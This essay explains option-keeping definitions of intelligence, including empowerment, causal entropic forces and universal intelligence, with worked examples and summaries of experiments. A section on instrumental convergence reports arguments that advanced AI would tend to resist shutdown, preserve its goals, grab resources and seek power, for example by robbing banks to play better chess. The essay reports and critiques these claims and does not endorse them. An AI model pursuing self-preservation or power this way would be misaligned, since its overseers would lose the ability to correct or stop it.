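# Empowerment and future-option maximisation as definitions of intelligent behaviour

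## What does it mean to define intelligence as keeping options open?

An option-keeping definition of intelligence defines intelligent behaviour as preserving or increasing the futures an agent can reach. Such definitions come from robotics, theoretical biology and statistical physics, and include empowerment and future-option maximisation. Some researchers only want a sensible way for a machine to act when nobody has given it a task, while others propose the idea as an account of intelligence itself.

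A robot is in a square room, five tiles by five. At each step it can move one tile up, down, left or right, or stay put. From the middle tile it can reach any of 13 tiles within two steps, but from a corner only 6. If the robot hasn't been given a task, the middle looks like the better place to wait, because most tasks that might come up would start closer to the middle than to the corner. If we define intelligence as keeping options open, the intelligent choice is the one that leaves more futures reachable.

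The middle's advantage depends on the horizon, or how far ahead one looks. Over four steps, the robot can reach all 25 tiles from the middle but only 15 from the corner. Over eight steps, it can reach every tile from either place, so the middle no longer has an advantage.

In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) simulated a physics version of the same case. They applied a force that pushed a particle in a two-dimensional box towards positions with more diverse future paths. The particle moved to the centre. They explained that the centre is the farthest point from the walls, so random motion starting there can follow the widest variety of paths. The same explanation would apply to the robot.

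### Intelligence as success at goals

The more usual approach starts from goals and counts an agent as intelligent to the extent that it achieves them. The best-known formal version comes from two AI theorists. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through definitions of human intelligence that psychologists and other experts had proposed, and took their common core to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote this as an equation:

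Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything the agent has seen, received and done so far.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The goal sits inside the environment, since the agent's aim is to collect whatever μ pays out.
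- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that specifies it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string almost always has high complexity.
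- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight on that environment. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.
- Υ(π) is the result, the universal intelligence of the agent.

The weights differ partly because E is infinite, which makes equal weights impossible. They also build in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. They wanted agents that choose the simple pattern to score better on average.

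An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it does very well in one fairly complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else. A crude learner that records which actions brought reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because K can't be computed, only approximated. The scores also depend on which universal computer one uses to measure program length. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for reasonable machines, but *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice as highly nontrivial.

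Reward appears in every term of this sum, so keeping options open adds to it only when doing so leads to more reward. Legg and Hutter considered an agent with no objective. They allowed that it might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but thought its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. Defenders of option-keeping disagree. They think there is an intelligent thing for the robot in the empty room to do, even though it has no objective.

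A second difference is that Υ is a score for agents, whereas the tile count is a score for situations. Defining intelligence with the tile count requires the further claim that intelligent agents are those that head for high-scoring situations, and that claim needs its own argument.

### Three claims

The literature tends to run together three claims about option-keeping, and they need different evidence.

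The identity claim is that intelligence is keeping options open. Wissner-Gross (2013) made this claim outright in *A new equation for intelligence*, a talk for a general audience. According to the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, he described intelligence as a force that "acts so as to maximize future freedom of action". In a more guarded journal article of the same year, Wissner-Gross and Freer mostly write of "adaptive behavior" and offer their work as a first step towards a formal link between intelligence and entropy.

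The drive claim, which is more modest, is that keeping options open is useful for an agent that has no task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a single utility function (a score that tells an agent which situations to prefer) that would work for any creature without being redesigned. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options, and that in the board game Othello the player with more available moves is, on average, better off. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a later survey, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. They call what people value here preparedness. They suggest that evolution may have produced organisms that act as if they were maximising their options when they have no specific goal, though they say that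 the work so far is not conclusive. Even if they are right, it would not follow that intelligence consists in keeping options open, just as the usefulness of avoiding pain does not make it a definition of intelligence.

If keeping options open is a sign of intelligence, one can measure how far a system does so and treat a high score as evidence of intelligence. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that their approach could yield measures of behavioural adaptiveness and sophistication for anything from biomolecules to planetary ecosystems. Salge and colleagues propose comparing the average empowerment of digital organisms before and after many generations of simulated evolution. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) presents empowerment as a way to characterise how efficiently an organism's sensing and acting work together. Adaptiveness and efficiency are not obviously the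 same as intelligence, so using these measures as evidence of intelligence needs further argument. But a measure can be a good sign of intelligence without being the same thing, as vocabulary size is a decent sign of schooling.

Suppose someone sends the robot to fetch a cup from the corner and wait there with it. The robot does so promptly and well, but ends up with fewer tiles in reach. This seems to count against the identity claim. It doesn't affect the drive claim, because this robot has a task, and the sign claim allows exceptions as long as they are rare. Wissner-Gross replies that pursuing a goal is like going through a tunnel, where the agent accepts fewer options now to reach more futures later. It is far from clear that every sensible errand leads to more futures later. Favourable evidence can mislead too. If a simulated system balances a pole without being told to, that supports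 the drive claim but does little to support the identity claim.

### Measuring how open the future is

Counting tiles works as long as every move succeeds. When outcomes depend on chance, some futures are more likely than others, so researchers use two quantities from information theory.

Entropy measures how uncertain or varied a set of outcomes is. To calculate it in bits, we multiply each outcome's probability p by log₂(1/p) and add up the results. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. Physicists often use natural logarithms instead, which give entropy in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

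Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin out of Ben's sight and calls out the result. If she always reports correctly, her call carries 1 bit about the coin. If she gets it wrong one time in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits, because 0.47 bits of the original uncertainty remain. If she guesses without looking, her call carries 0 bits.

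The entropy of an agent's future observations can be high even when the mutual information between its actions and those observations is zero. For example, if the robot faces a screen full of static, what it sees next will vary widely, but nothing it does will affect the picture. Causal entropic forces, the kind that moved the particle to the centre of its box, are based on the entropy of future paths. Empowerment is instead the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings, which is the largest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities can achieve.

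Both kinds of measure need a model of what leads to what. The standard one is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and usually a reward for each state. In the robot's room, the states are the 25 tiles and the actions are the five moves. If the floor is slippery, each move might have a one-in-ten chance of failing. The reward might be 1 on the tile with the cup and 0 elsewhere. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward in expectation.

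Most versions also have a discount rate, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With a rate of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.42 now, and an agent will not plan much more than 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter left discounting out of their definition of intelligence because any fixed horizon is too short for some task (five steps are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess) and because they did not want a free parameter. The robot's tile counts at two, four and eight steps suggest that option-keeping measures cannot avoid choosing a horizon.

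If the reward is removed from a Markov decision process, the states, actions and transitions remain. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call this a rewardless Markov decision process in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A definition of intelligence as keeping options open has roughly these elements to work with, so all the value has to come from where actions lead.

### Goals that serve other goals

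Keeping options open also matters in another tradition, but that one starts from goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. For a chess player who wants only to win, winning is a final goal and studying openings is an instrumental one.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that some instrumental goals will appear in almost any advanced AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he calls them drives, meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They include protecting itself, acquiring resources and preventing changes to its own goals. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) summarises the argument with a machine whose goal is to play good chess. The machine can't play chess when it is turned off, so it should try to stay on. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess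 robot could also use more computing power, and money for books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual wording and its name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources. He thinks the word "drive" is misleading here, since filing a tax return serves many human goals but hardly anyone feels a drive to do it. The thesis also allows exceptions, such as the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain after fixing itself to a rock, even though greater intelligence is normally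 useful.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he holds that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) includes keeping one's options open among the proposed convergent goals. On this view, an agent keeps its options open because it wants something else, and its intelligence lies in seeing that open options help it get that thing. Defining intelligence as keeping options open instead starts with the behaviour that Bostrom's argument is supposed to derive.

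### From options to power

This difference in starting point affects what to expect from advanced AI. In the talk, Wissner-Gross suggested that the urge to take control of all possible futures comes first, and that general intelligence may emerge from this "control-grabbing". Fiction about robot uprisings has the reverse order, with machines becoming intelligent and then trying to take over the world. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* presented the theory as an explanation of how a world-dominating superintelligence might come about.

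If intelligence is keeping options open, and having options is having power, then a more intelligent machine by definition seeks more power, regardless of its training or goals. Turner and colleagues instead model an intelligent agent as one that follows an optimal policy, define power separately as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and then try to prove a connection between the two. But the goal-based tradition also relies partly on definitions. Tarsney quotes Joseph Carlsmith, who has written at length on AI risk, as saying that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", and notes that the philosophers Gallow and Thorstad both find the existing case for convergent power-seeking inadequate.

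An argument is circular when a premise or definition already contains its conclusion. If someone defines intelligence as keeping options open, counts options as power, and concludes that advanced AI will seek power, have they learned anything about machines or only restated their definition? If they have only restated it, can anyone reach the same conclusion without that definition?

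## How does empowerment measure an agent's options?

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in their 2005 paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as a score that depends only on what an agent can do and what it can sense. They offered it as a rule of thumb for an agent that doesn't know what to do, and summed it up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

Klyubin and colleagues claimed that empowerment is universal, since the same formula covers a bacterium and a robot dog. They also claimed that it is local, meaning that an agent can calculate it from what it could bring about in the next few steps, without a long history or a map of the whole world. In their 2008 paper, they presented it as a default drive that might guide an organism where evolution has not yet supplied a more specific one, such as hunger or pain avoidance. They thought it unlikely that organisms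 calculate empowerment and maximise it directly.

None of this work defines intelligence. The 2005 paper describes a search for "a general principle for adaptive behavior", and the later one describes a search for a principle behind the evolution of sensing and acting. The 2013 survey by Salge and colleagues comes closer, because it links the search for task-free motives to the goal of general AI. But its hypothesis about AI is only the drive claim, that maximising empowerment produces behaviour that helps with a range of goals, and the identity claim goes beyond this.

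### From channel capacity to empowerment

In information theory, a channel is anything that turns an input into an output with fixed probabilities. How much information gets through depends on the channel and on how often the sender uses each input. Suppose Ann now picks heads or tails herself, and Ben mishears one call in ten. If she picks each equally often, the mutual information between her call and what he hears is 0.53 bits. If she picks heads nine times in ten, it falls to 0.21 bits, because Ben could usually have guessed her call. The channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve, so it depends only on the channel, and here it is 0.53 bits.

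Empowerment treats the world as a channel from an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings. For a horizon of n steps, it is

Eₙ(r) = max I(A; S), where the maximum is over all choices of p(a), and

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) · p(s|a) · log₂[p(s|a) / p(s)], with the sum running over every a and s.

- r is the state the agent starts in.
- A is a sequence of n actions, and a is one particular sequence.
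- S is the sensor reading after the last action, and s is one particular reading.
- p(a) is the probability of choosing sequence a. This is the part that we vary to find the maximum.
- p(s|a) is the probability that sequence a leads to reading s, which the world and the agent's body determine.
- p(s) is the overall probability of reading s, averaged over the sequences.

An agent has an empowerment of 0 bits if it has a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading, and 1 bit if it can reliably bring about either of two readings. When outcomes are deterministic, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of different readings the agent can reach, because the best p(a) makes all of them equally likely.

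Empowerment is lower when an action's outcome is random. Suppose a robot can either wait or push a stuck door, and a push opens the door half the time. The robot can't reliably open the door. Under the best p(a), it pushes 40% of the time, and its empowerment is only 0.32 bits.

The maximising distribution p(a) is part of the calculation and does not describe how the agent behaves. Klyubin and colleagues suggest imagining the agent without its controller and asking what the remaining "empty shell" could do from its current situation. An agent that seeks high empowerment uses the resulting number to compare situations, but it needs a separate rule for reaching those with higher empowerment.

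### The robot in the room

If the robot in the empty room has a sensor that reports which tile it is on, its empowerment is log₂ of the number of tiles it can reach. Within two steps, it can reach 13 tiles from the middle of the room (3.70 bits), 9 from the middle of a wall (3.17 bits) and 6 from a corner (2.58 bits). On an open floor, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 tiles within n steps.

The simplest rule for increasing this score is greedy. At each step, the robot calculates the two-step empowerment of every tile it could move to next, then moves to the tile with the highest value. Starting in a corner of the five-by-five room, it moves as follows.

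| Moves made | Position | Tiles within two steps | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Corner | 6 | 2.58 |
| 1 | Next to the corner, along a wall | 8 | 3.00 |
| 2 | Diagonally in from the corner | 11 | 3.46 |
| 3 | Beside the middle | 12 | 3.58 |
| 4 | Middle | 13 | 3.70 |

The robot takes one of the shortest routes to the middle and stays there. The maximising p(a) at the middle tile, by contrast, gives the robot an equal chance of being on each of the 13 tiles two steps later. A robot that acted on those probabilities would end up away from the middle 12 times out of 13.

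Greedy climbing works here because the score rises steadily towards the middle. In a maze, it can stop at a local peak, a spot that scores higher than its neighbours but lower than a junction further away. Salge and colleagues point out that a swinging pendulum has less trouble with local peaks, because its momentum carries it off them and through low-scoring positions to better ones.

### Why capacity and not random actions?

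It would be easier to measure the mutual information when the agent chooses all its actions with equal probability. In the open room this gives a slightly lower value, 3.54 bits instead of 3.70, because random moves reach the nearer tiles more often. Of the 25 possible pairs of moves, five bring the robot back to where it started and only one takes it two tiles to the right.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes a case where the mutual information under random choice is far below the capacity. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses at random, it almost always reaches the first state, and the mutual information is about 0.056 nats (the paper gives roughly 0.05), close to the zero it would be if every action did the same thing. The capacity reflects the agent's two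 real options. It is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, because the agent could choose the last action half the time.

The problem gets worse as the horizon grows, since most long sequences of random actions may lead to the same dead end. Jung and colleagues calculated both scores for a small world with three states, one of which the agent can't leave. In another state, the agent has two actions with different outcomes. Expressed as an effective number of options, that state's score under random choice fell from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps, while its empowerment stayed at 2.

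Measuring empowerment by channel capacity assumes that the agent could pick out the one useful action sequence among thousands. If one of an agent's hundred actions has a different effect from the rest, an outside observer would calculate the same empowerment whether the agent has never discovered that action or uses it daily.

### Calculating the score

If each action has a certain outcome, empowerment can be calculated by counting the distinct possible outcomes. If outcomes are uncertain, the standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm (1972), which finds the best probability distribution over actions, p(a), by repeatedly correcting an estimate.

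1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Work out p(s), the overall probability of each final reading.
3. For each sequence, calculate d, the average of log[p(s|a) / p(s)] over the readings it can lead to. A sequence has a high d if its results are rare among the results of the others.
4. Multiply each sequence's probability by e^d, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
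5. Estimate the empowerment as the average of d over the sequences, weighted by their new probabilities and with d recalculated for them. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example with 100 actions, each action starts with a probability of 0.01. The odd action leads to a state whose overall probability is 0.01, so its d is log(100) and step 4 multiplies its probability by 100. The other 99 actions lead to a state whose overall probability is 0.99, so step 4 barely changes their probabilities. After rescaling, the odd action has a probability of one half and the other 99 share the remaining half. One round is enough here because no outcome depends on chance, but noisy worlds need more rounds.

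Empowerment is hard to compute mainly because the number of possible action sequences grows so quickly. An agent with five possible moves has 25 sequences over two steps, 3,125 over five and almost ten million over ten. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut called impoverished empowerment, which keeps only the few sequences that add most to the score and builds longer sequences from the states where those end.

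Physical systems such as pendulums present a second difficulty because their positions and speeds vary continuously. If a motor could take any setting and a sensor could read the result perfectly, the capacity would be infinite, so programmers have to add noise to the model. Jung and colleagues added Gaussian noise and estimated d from 200 random outcomes per sequence. With 125 sequences, each round of the algorithm takes about three million operations, and the program has to run the algorithm separately for every state being compared.

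For cameras, many joints or long horizons, even this is too slow, and one can settle for a variational lower bound. The idea is to add a guesser, which sees the final reading and tries to say which sequence the agent performed. If q(a|s) is the probability that the guesser gives to sequence a after reading s, then

I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + the average of log₂ q(a|s),

where H(A) is the entropy of the agent's choice of sequence. The two sides are equal when the guesser's probabilities are exactly right. One can train a neural network as the guesser and a second one to choose the sequences, adjusting both to raise the right-hand side. In Ann's case, H(A) is 1 bit when she picks heads and tails equally often. A guesser who trusts what he hears 90% of the time gets the true 0.53 bits, but one who trusts it only 60% gets 0.20. So a bad guesser makes an agent look less empowered than it is. If the guesser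 is worse in some situations than in others, the bound can also rank situations in the wrong order, which matters more for an agent that uses the score to decide where to go.

These methods usually calculate open-loop empowerment, in which the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In the closed-loop version, later actions can depend on what the agent senses along the way. Suppose each of the robot's moves fails one time in ten, and it has two steps to get to the next tile. It succeeds 90% of the time if it must commit in advance to moving and then waiting, but 99% of the time if it can check where it is and try again after a failure. Salge and colleagues cite an example from Philippe Capdepuy's work in which feedback raises empowerment. They expected feedback to make little difference in most settings while requiring much more computation, and most of the research they surveyed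 is open-loop.

### What the sensor and the horizon do to the score

Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can sense. In another 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand. These count as one option if the agent's sensor detects only which page is showing, but as two if it also detects what the hands feel. Similarly, being able to make a particular neuron fire adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the effect, even if a neurosurgeon could observe it.

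An agent that maximises empowerment may approach an object, avoid it or ignore it, depending on what the agent can sense and whether it can push the object. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an endless grid and calculated five-step empowerment around it. Far from the box, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. If it can push the box and see where the box ends up, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits nearby, because walks that end in the same cell can leave the box in different places. If it can push the box but can't see it, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. If the box can't move, it blocks some of the agent's paths, and empowerment falls to 5.86 bits beside it whether or not the agent can see it.

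They also used simulated evolution to design the agent's sensor. The agent lived on a grid with a signal source at the centre, and its sensor reported which of up to 20 nearby points had the strongest signal. Evolution favoured sensors that gave high four-step empowerment, with a tiny penalty for each point. At the source, the best sensor gave 4.32 bits, enough for the agent to choose among all 20 readings. Twenty cells east and twenty north of the source, the best gave 2.81 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven. Near the source, the evolved points formed a cluster that showed roughly where it was, while further away they formed an arc that showed only its direction.

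Klyubin and colleagues took results like these as evidence that empowerment fits a body to its surroundings. But they also imagined a creature living in permanent darkness. If maintaining sensors uses resources, selection for empowerment would remove the creature's eyes, unless it could produce a flash that they could see. It would then keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing was useful. Empowerment measures an agent's ability to cause effects it can sense, and treating those effects as useful requires a further assumption.

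An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows about its situation. In the 2008 paper, a Sony AIBO robot dog lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds, 1,000 times, while an infrared sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. The experimenters sometimes put a book there, which changed the effect of each tilt. They searched for a two-state memory that would raise the robot's average empowerment. When knowing whether the book was there clearly raised empowerment, the best memories generally achieved most of that gain, even though the search used only the robot's own actions and sensor readings.

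The horizon is the other main choice, and Klyubin and colleagues call it the main free variable of the model. With a horizon of one step, the robot in the room has the same score on all nine inner tiles, so greedy climbing takes it away from the walls but not to the middle. With eight steps, every tile scores log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits, so the robot has no reason to move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no basis for choosing where to go. In a maze of ten by ten cells, empowerment at five steps ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells). At 100 steps it would be the same throughout the maze.

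A longer horizon can also reverse a preference. Chasing prey uses up a predator's time and energy, which lowers its empowerment over the next few minutes, but a meal prolongs its life and raises its empowerment over weeks. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that with a sufficiently long horizon, the same principle would also explain the pursuit of particular targets, at least for systems that have to sustain themselves. This makes the theory harder to test, because if a short horizon explains resting and a long one explains hunting, almost any behaviour will fit unless something fixes the horizon beforehand.

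### Balancing, swinging and exploring

The best-known early demonstration, from the 2008 paper, is balancing a pole hinged on top of a cart. At each step, the program pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. Klyubin and colleagues scored each state by its ten-step empowerment, calculated over all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes. The sensor reading was the pole's final angle, sorted into 101 bins. The program always made the push that led to the higher score, and this balanced the pole even though the program had no explicit balancing goal.

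A pole past a certain angle will fall whatever the cart does, so its empowerment is zero, while an upright pole can still end up at many angles. A pole that leans slightly while swinging back towards the vertical scores up to 0.07 bits more than an upright one, but the cart can't get itself into those states. Klyubin and colleagues concede that someone might want the pole to fall to the right, and that a cart maximising empowerment would not do this. They reply that an upright pole is easy to drop to the right, whereas a fallen one can't get back up. This is a good defence of empowerment as a drive, since it shows why upright is a sensible position in which to wait for instructions.

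Jung and colleagues applied empowerment to harder problems. In the first, a motor has to raise a one-kilogram pole that starts out hanging straight down. The motor has only about half the torque needed to hold the pole horizontal, so it must swing the pole back and forth to build up speed. The program chose among five torques and looked three steps ahead. In a 20-second run it swung the pole up and kept it there, following nearly the same path as a program that had calculated the fastest solution to that specific task. The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles and speeds. It also brought a two-link gymnast, the acrobot, into a handstand, but for this task the experimenters had supplied a balancing action that works only near the handstand position.

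The programs had no goal, but the experimenters chose the settings with a desired behaviour in mind. Jung and colleagues say that for each experiment they informally looked for the shortest horizon that gave the desired effect, and that they had no better way than trial and error to choose the horizon, step size and noise together. Such choices can change the outcome. Salge and colleagues describe a faster approximation, which treats the final reading as a linear function of the actions plus noise and also requires a limit on the motor's power. With a low limit the pendulum swings up, but with a high one it can stay hanging at the bottom, because a strong enough motor can reach every relevant position from there. Staying there is arguably sensible, but it would not be a convincing demonstration of intelligence.

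Jung and colleagues also tested empowerment as a guide to exploration. This time the program did not know how the pendulum worked and had to learn a model of it from experience, with extra credit for actions whose results it couldn't yet predict. They compared this program with RMAX, a reinforcement learning algorithm that treats unvisited states as more attractive than the goal. RMAX received an explicit but sparse cost function, which assigned the same cost to every state outside a tiny region around the upright position. The empowerment program settled into steady behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps each. RMAX took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states, although it ended with a somewhat better score on the cost function.

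Empowerment accounts for only part of the difference in speed. The empowerment program learned with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that generalises from a few examples to nearby states, while RMAX had to visit the cells of a grid one by one. Jung and colleagues explain that Gaussian processes would have failed for RMAX because the early samples would have led them to predict the same cost everywhere. The empowerment program had no cost function to learn. It also benefited because the goal happened to be where empowerment was high. If the task had been to hold the pole at a slant, the program would have brought it upright just as quickly and failed the task.

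Empowerment can also rise at the places that matter for an ordinary job. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi that had to collect and deliver a passenger on a five-by-five grid. The score was generally high in the centre and low in the corners, but it rose around the waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, around the destination, because the taxi could do something at each place that it couldn't do elsewhere. The score would not rise in this way more than three steps from those places, so a taxi that followed it might never get close enough to find the passenger.

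### Building in a block world

In these experiments the agent mostly moves to a better position. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, asked whether an agent would also improve its surroundings. They built a small world of blocks in the style of the video game Minecraft, where an agent can walk, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. With 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, there are about 15 quadrillion possible sequences, so the program tried 1,000 random ones from each state it was considering and counted the different locations where the agent ended up. The agent's sensor registered only its location, so moving blocks had value only through its effect on where the agent could then go.

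Sampling of this kind tends to miss outcomes that few action sequences lead to. If ten outcomes are equally likely, 50 samples will find nearly all of them. If 91% of the sequences lead to one outcome and 1% lead to each of the other nine, 100 samples will find between six and seven outcomes on average, according to Salge and colleagues' formula. The method therefore favours places the agent can reach by many routes. Salge and colleagues consider this an advantage because the agent is less likely to lose access to those places.

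Salge and colleagues gave the same program three different bodies and let each act for 1,000 turns in a space of three by three by eight blocks, filled with earth to a height of five. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels. A flying agent, for which blocks were only obstacles, cleared a shaft down the middle. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was. They then recalculated the scores with a different body in the agent's place, and found that the climber and the flyer had each made a world that suited its own body better than the other's.

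The agent that couldn't climb also shows a weakness of the score. Its empowerment included all the places it could reach by digging down, although it could never have got out again and never chose to dig down. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which the agent can return.

In a second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world, and the climbing agent started on the smaller side. The agent would die if it stood next to lava, and no action would have any effect after that, so death had zero empowerment without an added penalty. The agent usually picked up a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. It compared empowerment only one move ahead, but holding a block already let it reach more locations within 15 steps, so each stage of building the bridge raised its empowerment. The agent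 had an exact model of how blocks and lava behave, so it did not have to learn that lava kills.

In a third world, lava started above the ground and spread every five turns. The runs began from identical positions and differed only in their random sampling. One agent ended up on an island it had built in the lava, another dug tunnels underground, and a third stopped the flow with a dam and a trench.

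## What are causal entropic forces, and do they produce intelligent behaviour?

A causal entropic force pushes a system in the direction that increases the variety of its possible futures fastest, and it pushes harder where that variety rises more steeply. It combines a score for each situation with a rule for moving to better ones, which an agent that follows empowerment needs separately. Wissner-Gross and Freer arrived at it by modifying a kind of force that physicists already use.

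### From rubber bands to futures

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because of entropy. The long molecules inside it have few ways to lie straight and a vast number of ways to crumple, so the random jostling of heat tends to crumple them, which shortens the band. Physicists call this kind of pull an entropic force and write it as

F = T ∇S.

S is the entropy of all the arrangements the system could be in, given some overall description such as the length of the band, and T is the temperature. The gradient ∇S gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises.

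This entropy concerns arrangements at a single moment. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced the arrangements with paths, where a path is everything the system does between the present and the horizon τ. They grouped together all the paths that start from the same present state and defined the causal path entropy of that state as

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) · ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t).

- X is the present state of the system, which is also x(0), the starting point of every path.
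- x(t) is one path, a full record of positions and momenta from time 0 to time τ.
- Pr(x(t)|x(0)) is the probability that the system takes that path, allowing for everything its surroundings might do in the meantime.
- ∫ … Dx(t) means adding up over every possible path.
- k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which puts the result into physicists' units.

This is the entropy of a coin toss again, with whole futures in place of heads and tails. The causal entropic force at the present state X₀ is then

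F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ).

The force has two free parameters, the horizon and the causal path temperature T_c. Doubling T_c doubles the force.

A particle in a corridor of five cells moves at random to a neighbouring cell at each step, and the horizon is two steps. From the middle cell it has four equally likely paths, so the causal path entropy there is 2 bits. From an end cell it has one possible first move and two equally likely paths, so the entropy is 1 bit. The cells in between have 1.5 bits. The entropy rises towards the middle, so the force points there from both ends.

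Wissner-Gross and Freer list three cases in which the force vanishes. It vanishes if the system behaves the same way wherever it is, as in an endless corridor, where every cell has 2 bits. It vanishes as the horizon shrinks to zero, because the paths have no time to diverge. It also vanishes if the system and its surroundings are both deterministic, because each state then has only one future. An agent's empowerment can still be high in such a world.

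The simulations connect the parts to be pushed to a heat bath, a source of random kicks at short, regular intervals. With this setup, the formula becomes a procedure for calculating the force.

1. Consider many random futures from the present state.
2. Note the direction of the first kick in each.
3. Average these kicks, giving more weight to those that lead to more diverse futures.
4. Push in the resulting direction, with a strength proportional to T_c divided by the temperature of the bath.

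The diversity in step 3 covers every part of the system, including parts that the force doesn't act on.

### Four simulations

In the simplest simulation, the force drove the particle to the centre of its box. Ordinary diffusion would also have moved the particle's average position towards the centre, but its most likely position would have stayed at its starting point.

In the second simulation, a pole initially hung straight down from a cart. The force acted only on the cart, yet the cart swung the pole up and kept it upright, with a wobble that Wissner-Gross and Freer compared to the way people sway when standing still. They explain that moving an upright pole to any other angle takes little energy. A pole that keeps spinning also passes through every angle, but always in the same direction, so its range of possible future momenta is narrower.

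The third simulation copied experiments in which chimpanzees and crows use one object to get at another. A large disc stood for the animal. One small disc, the tool, lay in the open, and another lay inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. The force acted on the large disc, which knocked the tool into the tube. The tool hit the trapped disc and freed it, so the large disc could push it around.

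The fourth simulation copied experiments in which pairs of chimpanzees, rooks or elephants pull both ends of a rope at the same time to fetch something out of reach. Two discs, each driven by its own causal entropic force, sat in separate compartments with a pair of light discs as handles. A string joined the handles and ran round a movable bar, which held a target disc out of reach of the two driven discs. The driven discs first lined up with each other and then pushed down on the handles at the same time, which brought the target disc within reach of both.

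Interesting behaviour appeared in all four systems when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough. The force's energy, k_B T_c, had to exceed the typical energy of the system's motion, such as the energy needed to lift the hanging pole. The horizon had to exceed the system's typical timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

As far as Wissner-Gross and Freer knew, no simple physical process had passed such tests of animal cognition before. How impressive this is depends on how much of the solution they built into the set-up. For the cooperation puzzle, Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that the two discs exerted a much larger force on the third disc by pulling together than by pulling alone or out of sync. They also started the two discs at unequal positions, so that the string would slip away from one of them unless the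 discs coordinated their timing. These choices are not improper, since people who test elephants make similar ones. But the result shows only that the force can produce cooperation when cooperation has a large advantage.

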